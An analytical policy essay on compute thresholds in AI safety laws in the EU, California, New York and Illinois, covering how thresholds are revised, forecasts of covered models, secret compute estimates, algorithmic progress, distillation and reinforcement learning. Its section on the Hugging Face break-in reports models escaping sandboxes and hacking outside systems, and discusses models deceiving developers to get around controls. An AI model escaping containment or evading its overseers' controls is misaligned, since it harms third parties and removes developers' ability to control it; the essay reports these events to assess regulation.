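New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if this cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended thresholds closely follow California's.

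Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026. The act has the same 10^26 compute threshold and the same revenue threshold as the other two. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it goes further than they do by requiring an annual independent audit. The audits and the duties of large developers start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

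McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois compute threshold back to Biden's order. When the Illinois legislature copied it, the threshold was more than two and a half years old and the order had been revoked for almost 18 months. Had the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would have become about 40 times larger since the threshold was set. Three legislatures copying the threshold is no evidence that it was still at the right level. A shared threshold makes compliance easier, but it also makes revision harder, because a state that changes its threshold alone no longer matches the others.

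### Who can change the numbers

| Text | Who revises | Effect | Can the metric change? | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce secretary | Binding | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Binding unless Parliament or Council objects | Partly | Reflect the state of the art |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Binding | No | Cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm |
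| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Binding | Yes | Cover well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology | Advice to the legislature | Yes, by a new statute | Cover frontier models and well-resourced developers |

The aims matter because they can require a regulator to change the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, in line with the estimates from 2024. A regulator would have to divide the threshold by 2.5 each year to keep covering models of the same ability, but multiply it by four to cover only the frontier. The ratio between the two thresholds would grow tenfold each year. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after three years would be 6.4 × 10^24 under the first aim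 and 6.4 × 10^27 under the second.

SB 1047 directed its agency to base threshold updates on risk, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to base them on the frontier of AI development. The EU's clause is ambiguous. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, considering developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower it. The clause doesn't mention new evidence about which models are dangerous, which Heim and Koessler consider the most important reason for a revision.

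The Commission has no fixed date for a review, but it can change the FLOP threshold by delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators.

SB 1047 set fixed dates for updating its threshold but gave the agency a narrower power, since it could set the threshold only in compute, much as the 1997 law on computer exports had limited officials to MTOPS. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already found likely to cause serious harm, along with federal thresholds and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, then had to approve the threshold. Different bodies would have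 proposed and approved the number, a separation the broadband benchmark lacks. Board members could not have a financial interest in a company they regulated.

### What SB 53 lost between July and September

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 corrected that flaw. It let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 2027 and then every year. The new definition could use model capabilities or money instead of compute. The Attorney General had to prefer definitions that were simple, that developers could apply before training, and that outsiders could verify. Heim and Koessler value training compute for much the same qualities. If the Attorney General issued no regulation, the 10^26 threshold stayed in force.

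The July draft also limited this power, so it would not have let officials deal with dangerous models from small companies either. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could cause a catastrophe, the Attorney General could only send the legislature a report with a proposal. Covering those developers would have required a new statute.

In September legislators replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which can propose a different metric but cannot adopt one. The department must consider much the same factors as the Attorney General would have, and it should follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the replacement among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes removed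 independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had added the $100 million threshold in July to protect start-ups.

The enacted law makes the definition slower to update. A new definition could have been in force on 1 January 2027 under the July draft, but the enacted law only requires the department's first recommendations by that date. The legislature then has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold in that year, the definition will fall behind by a further factor of four even if everyone agrees on the change, and without agreement the old threshold will stay in force.

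There was a reasonable case for limiting the Attorney General's power, since that office also enforces the law and would have been deciding whom it could prosecute. Companies could understandably want elected legislators to make that choice. But the legislature could have met this concern by giving the binding power to another agency, or by requiring a board's approval, as SB 1047 would have. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had recommended mechanisms for updating the numbers and for replacing the metrics. The enacted law provides for regular advice on both.

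SB 53 also dropped a smaller safeguard from SB 1047, the yearly inflation adjustment. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is a fixed dollar amount, like the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. At 3 percent inflation, it would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years, which is slow enough for the legislature to ignore. None of these laws sets an end date for its compute threshold, as NIST does for encryption strengths, so each threshold stays in force unless someone changes it.

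## How many models cross the compute thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers train larger ones. Critics call this over-inclusion, but the covered models are hard to count because developers often keep the figures needed secret.

### The forecast of April 2025

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 released models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. When they wrote, about 30 models had passed the lower threshold and two had passed the higher one. The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

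| Year | Total above 10^25 at year's end | Total above 10^26 at year's end | New models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning used 296 models from 2017 to 2023, taken from a database of notable AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. They left out 2024 because that year's records looked incomplete. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised test, had over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train.

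The projection starts with the total computation that the world would use for AI. An earlier forecast implied that this total would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the training compute in the database had grown by a factor of 6.3 a year. Averaging the two, with three times as much weight on the lower figure, gives a growth factor of about 4.1. The projection then assumes that 40 percent of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

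The last step was to divide this training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, the share that went to models of size m or smaller was close to

(m / M)^k

where M is the largest training run of the year and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute use 90 percent of the total, and models in the next tenfold band down use 9 percent. The researchers drew models at random from each band until they had used up its compute, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

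When the same model was run for 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90 percent interval. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the model's assumptions were partly based on those same years. The forecast for 2028 also depends on a judgement about growth. Giving the two growth figures equal weight raises the median count for the 10^25 threshold from 165 to 195.

Smaller models are a larger source of uncertainty. The database misses many models far behind the frontier because few of them become notable, and by 2028 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will probably be far behind. When Kumar and Manning allowed for this by assigning much more compute to smaller models, the median rose to 359. Their figures also don't show how many models the law will cover. For instance, the EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and the forecast leaves out the modified models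 that those rules can treat as new.

### Why a relative threshold catches a steady number

Kumar and Manning also tested the kind of moving threshold that Heim and Koessler mention, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The median number of new models above such a threshold stays between 14 and 16 a year.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose developers spend T on training in a year, and the largest run takes a share s of it, so that M = sT. Models between M/10 and M use 90 percent of T, and their typical size is about M/√10. The number of such models is therefore

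N ≈ 0.9T / (sT/√10) ≈ 2.8 / s

T cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier depends only on how concentrated training is. If developers use ten times as much compute, these models become ten times larger, but their number stays the same. There are about 57 if the largest run takes 5 percent of the year's training compute, 14 if it takes 20 percent, and 6 if it takes half.

The steady count follows from the assumption that concentration won't show a trend, which the forecast cannot test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) leaves the question open. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 notable models with training compute near that of the largest run, if only one or two companies can afford to compete, to 56 if investment booms and spreads.

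The count above a fixed threshold accelerates because of the same arithmetic. If k is 1, each tenfold band of compute contains about 15 new models a year. When the largest run grows by a factor of 4.1 in a year, it moves about 0.6 of a band further above the threshold, which adds about nine models to the yearly number of new ones. Kumar and Manning's medians fit this pattern, rising from 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 over the next three years.

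### Epoch AI's counts

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 at the midpoint, close to Epoch AI's count. But Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, which other estimates place above 10^26.

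There is much less data for 2026. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models on a widely used chart of training compute have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 is close, but the two forecasts drew on the same database, so their agreement is weak support for either.

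The forecast's inputs are easier to check than the number of models. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, not far below the 4.1 that Kumar and Manning assumed for computation used for AI. However, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match, and the forecast for 2028 may prove too high.

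According to the same page, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Yet a 2026 Epoch AI summary still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 3. Either someone has since finished a much larger run without disclosing it, or the largest runs have stopped growing as fast.

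### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

If Epoch AI knows the size of a model and of its training data, it uses the 6 × N × D rule. Otherwise it tries to work from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of an OpenAI image model trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming that the chips ran at 30 percent of that speed, the total is

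2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their chips' peak speed, so a wrong guess about this percentage can shift an estimate of training compute by two-thirds. Mistaking 8-bit for 16-bit training, or the reverse, can shift it by a factor of two.

When a model has too few published details, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount that matches the new model's scores. In a check on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would put the model above a 10^25 threshold.

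Labels in the database show whether a record could be off by a factor of 3, 10 or about 30. On the list of 33 models, Epoch AI described nine entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure, but Epoch AI included them because the models performed well and their developers had enough chips for a training run of that size.

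Other outsiders face the same difficulty. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while others put it closer to 10^26. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year used less than 10^26, Nesov worked out how the Opus 4 models could have needed only about a quarter of his guess.

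These problems bias the count in both directions. Leaving out models without an estimate makes the count too low, particularly at 10^26, because most of the missing models are leading ones. Estimating compute from test scores tends to make the count too high, because algorithmic progress makes a newer model look as if its developer used more compute than it did. For this reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

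Even if estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, errors can inflate the count of models above a threshold when more models are just below it than just above it. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, 15 models fell between 10^24 and 10^25 and only four were higher. If every estimate were off by a random factor, more models would probably move up across 10^25 than down.

Regulators can get better figures than the public, because a company that notifies them can calculate its own training compute. But the public cannot check how many models the rules cover or whether a company has failed to notify. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) argues that companies should have to publish their compute figures, which they already track.

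### Three years with a fixed and a moving threshold

Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and grows fivefold a year. One regulator keeps its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and another always sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest run. The table is based on 15 new models a year in each tenfold band of compute, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run (FLOP) | New models above it |
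|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 10 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 21 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 31 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 42 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 15 |

The fixed threshold covers four times as many new models in the last year as at the start. The moving threshold starts at half the fixed one and ends more than 60 times higher.

Training compute may grow more slowly than this. Epoch AI estimates that developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year, and expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Without further lengthening, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. About 36 new models would still cross the fixed threshold in the final year, instead of 42.

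Under the moving threshold, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be the largest in the world at the start, but a new model trained with the same compute about 17 months later would be exempt. The later model would also be more capable. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so after 17 months the same compute would achieve what takes 2 to 11 times as much at the start.

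A moving threshold can also jump. Before Grok 3 appeared in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. Grok 3 would have raised a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. From the next update on, a new model the size of GPT-4o would have been exempt because xAI had trained a much larger one. The largest run also doesn't grow with every release. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The regulator also has to know how large the largest run was. Relying on outside estimates of xAI's disputed run could have put the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26.

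### Whether a growing count is a fault

Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models above the thresholds could overstretch regulators and burden too many developers. Falling costs could bring smaller developers under the rules. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024. Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. If rental prices fall accordingly, the same run would cost about $2 million in 2027, which many start-ups could afford.

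Complying with the rules and enforcing them takes less work than the number of models suggests. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company that has already secured its systems and written its risk procedures can reuse much of that work for its next model, and the regulator already knows the company.

The opposing view is that the threshold should stay the same as long as the danger does. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon, the hundredth such model is as dangerous as the first. Similarly, towns don't raise their speed limits because more cars can exceed them. On this view, regulators should use the number of models above the threshold to decide how many staff to hire, but not to decide where to set the threshold.

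Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The second view has some merit, because the largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has dealt with before, while people have had time to study older models and prepare defences. This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Software companies can fix the flaws that last year's model can find, but a model that gives useful instructions for making a pathogen doesn't become safer when a larger one comes out.

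Over-inclusion depends on the share of covered models that are harmless. If one in ten models above the threshold is dangerous, and that share holds as the count rises from 10 to 42, the regulator has about four dangerous models to find instead of one, and each examination is as likely to find one as before. The threshold has become over-inclusive only if the dangerous share has fallen. Neither forecast estimates that share, and it can't be worked out from a count of models. Regulators would have to test models on both sides of the threshold to find out.

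Still, a regulator with a fixed staff can spend only about a quarter as long on each of 42 models as it could on each of 10. It could keep a fixed threshold for notification, which takes little staff time, and reserve full examinations for the 15 or so models nearest the frontier and any others that show warning signs. The moving threshold would then determine only which models the regulator examines first, and the regulator would still have a record of a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

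## Capable models below the compute thresholds

Larger training runs push more models above a fixed compute threshold, but better training methods let more capable models stay below it. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts AI developers with banks. Banks generally want to grow, so many eventually cross an asset threshold. Compute, however, is a cost that every developer tries to cut, and a threshold gives developers one more reason to cut it.

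### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare two models from different years that reach the same score. If the older model took C₁ operations to train, the newer one took C₂, and they are t years apart, the yearly factor is

g = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

Suppose reaching a given score took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and 1.25 × 10^24 in 2025. The compute needed fell by a factor of eight in two years, so it halved every eight months, and g is about 2.8.

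Two models rarely match so neatly, so researchers fit one curve to many models, relating each model's loss (its average error in predicting text it has not seen) to its size, training data and date. They count any improvement explained by the date, after allowing for size and data, as algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months.

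At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in about 2.2 years, based on the drift formula. The table applies this estimate to President Biden's October 2023 threshold, assuming the rate has held since the data ended.

| Halving time | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
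| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 3.9 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

A regulator would need a threshold of about 4 × 10^24 today to keep covering models of the same ability. But the interval around that estimate runs from less than a sixth of it to four times as much, which is too wide to set a new threshold by calculation alone.

### Is progress speeding up?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where these efficiency gains came from. The 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Innovations that others had measured contributed a further factor of less than ten. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer,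 the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute, so experiments on small models barely show it. After allowing for this, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,930 times.

If these findings are right, small models have improved much more slowly than an eight-month halving time suggests, and a laboratory training with 10^23 FLOP has not been catching up with the frontier as quickly as feared. The average rate is also a poor guide to any particular year, because so much of the gain came from the transformer, invented in 2017.

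More recent evidence points to faster progress, though it is harder to tell how much of this comes from better methods. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speed-up beginning in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

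OpenAI has since published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better methods and more code in the training data would all reduce loss, so a new rate of algorithmic progress can't be calculated from these losses alone.

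The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is very different from the finding of Ho and colleagues, who attributed most of the gains up to 2023 to greater compute. If algorithms now account for most of the progress, a compute threshold tracks only the smaller part of it. And if the halving time has shortened from eight months to four, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in 1.1 years, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a law.

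### More computation per answer

Computation can make a model more capable after training as well as during it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored higher on hard problems when it worked on them for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model's ability then depends partly on what its user is willing to spend, so a compute total fixed at the end of training can't describe it. Caputo (2025) made a similar point in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* about the laws that governments were then writing, most of which were based on the assumption that developers would reach new abilities through larger runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

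A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to produce a token, compared with 6N for each token in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^16 if the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens. After 450 million of these longer replies, the model will have used as much computation on replies as it did in training, but the computation used on replies doesn't count towards the threshold.

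The expense limits the danger somewhat, because the user pays for the extra computation with every answer. Someone sending a million fraudulent messages could not afford a hundredfold increase in the cost of each one, but someone who needs a single good answer about a pathogen could.

How much recent progress depends on inference spending is disputed. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title. One test is to compare how quickly the inference cost per task is rising with how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. If cost is rising faster, companies are paying more per unit of task length. If it is rising more slowly, most of the improvement is in the models themselves, and algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the thresholds than inference is.

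### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer copy much of a stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. In January 2025 DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and used them to fine-tune smaller models. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and that version solved 47 percent.

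The copying took very little computation. Assume that the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and that the smaller model went through them twice, which makes 8 billion tokens. The fine-tuning took

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing the examples took about 3 × 10^20 more FLOP. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model. Distillation therefore added about 0.05% to the compute already used.

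The EU's guidelines require counting the compute used to generate training data, but this makes almost no difference here. The fine-tuning is also far below the guidelines' one-third test for modified models. The smaller model improved because of the much larger effort that had gone into R1, which a count of its own training compute leaves out. The $5 million test for distilled models in New York's original bill would not have covered the smaller model either. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, several thousand times what DeepSeek needed for the distillation.

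However, distillation requires access to a stronger model, and the copy seldom matches the original outside the kinds of problem in its training examples. A regulator that already covers the stronger model can ask that model's developer to watch for customers collecting outputs on a large scale. This monitoring does not help if the developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

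Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. The comparisons he published show how much difference RL can make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained on a much larger scale, had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 (凤凰网科技 2026, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, a Chinese news report).

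Unlike inference, RL counts towards the thresholds in California and the EU, but an operation used for RL can add more ability than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives reasoning training as the main example of how much techniques differ in the ability they add for the same amount of computation. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 1 percent for RL. If it then uses ten times as much RL, the model may improve a great deal, but the total rises only from 6.06 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25. The developer would need nearly 70 times the original amount of RL to reach 10^26.

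This gap may close without any change in the law. During pretraining a model learns something from every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, estimates that a model can learn between a thousand and a million times less information per hour from RL than from pretraining. The early gains took little compute because developers had hardly used RL before. If further gains require RL runs as large as pretraining runs, total training compute will rise and the thresholds will cover more of these models again.

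| Law | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Inference after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | Counted | Fine-tuning and data generation counted | Not counted |
| California SB 53 | Counted | Fine-tuning counted | Not counted |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not spelled out | Separate $5 million test | Not counted |

New York's amended thresholds and Illinois's closely follow California's. When a new model is distilled from a stronger one, none of these laws counts the compute used to train the stronger model, unless the new model is a modified version of the stronger one.

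### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including models that had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report. He expected progress to accelerate further as AI systems did more of the research, even if training runs hardly grew.

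California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26, so for much of 2026 some of the most capable models in the world were below the thresholds meant to identify them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably did better. Anthropic has recommended the same figure to American lawmakers since June, and McCandlish expected it to bring more Claude models under the rules. The disclosure also makes Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 look high, since Anthropic is one of the three companies that train the most large models.

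McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. A contributor to backslashN's forum thread reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is still unclear how Anthropic counts compute for a model that learned partly from a larger one. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to distillation from Mythos 5, one of the company's largest models. If so, the compute used to train Opus 4.8 alone would understate the compute its abilities depended on.

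The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took about 10^27, based on how much computing capacity Anthropic had. If these estimates are right, the American threshold still covers the strongest models but misses those just below them.

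The 10^26 FLOP threshold may soon stop covering models as capable as Fable 5.0. Nesov estimates that training methods introduced in 2026 have the same effect as using about three times as much compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he assumes, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26, and any further efficiency gain would put it below the threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

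In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. SB 53 had been in force since January, but none of these events triggered it.

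McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a compute threshold. He acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he was presumably inferring that OpenAI's models were below 10^26. Outsiders can't tell whether the two models were above or below the threshold.

SB 53 is not limited to released models, so the two models' unreleased status doesn't explain why OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. OpenAI's own proposal suggests that it does. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. But the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer, which already includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier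 model. The risk summaries that large developers send the state, which are confidential according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, also cover models in internal use. Developers owe a public report only at or before deployment, according to the National Law Review. This explains why the public knew nothing about the two models beforehand.

An event counts as a "critical safety incident" under the statute only if it fits one of four descriptions, all of which require a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

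| What the developer must report | Does the break-in fit, if the models were above 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

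Only the last description comes close. The models did get past OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer for the company could argue that they exploited a technical weakness without deceiving anyone, or that an attack on one company's servers did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The state also seems to have read the law narrowly. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase fits the definition of an incident at least as well as it fits the compute number.

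The compute threshold alone may have exempted the break-in from reporting, but it was probably not the only obstacle. If legislators had lowered the threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, OpenAI could still have concluded that it had nothing to report. The outcome would have depended on the model's training compute, which only OpenAI knows, if they had kept 10^26 and widened the definition of an incident.

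The final amendments to the bill, in September 2025, tightened both restrictions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and narrowed the definitions of several terms. For example, legislators folded "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would not have covered the break-in either if the two OpenAI models were below its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed it. Its definition of an incident was broader than SB 53's and included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt.

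California's review of the law, published in November 2026, concentrates on incidents and testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that by then there had been dozens of cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The review's main recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and state power to order a dangerous model shut down. None of them sets a new compute threshold, which supports the view that the definition of an incident was the larger problem. However, the review also calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make a state that adopted them less dependent on the 10^26 threshold.

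*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise urges California to make sure that companies tell the state enough about serious incidents. The report describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence that later laws can use. The law did poorly by that standard in the summer of 2026, because the state learned of the most important evidence so far from a company's voluntary announcement.

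### What training compute can still do

Compute still matters. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a better training method lets more developers achieve a given ability and lets those with the most compute go further than anyone has before. New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first at the companies with the most compute and later at other developers. If that is right, a regulator who examines the largest models gets some warning of what smaller ones will soon be able to do.

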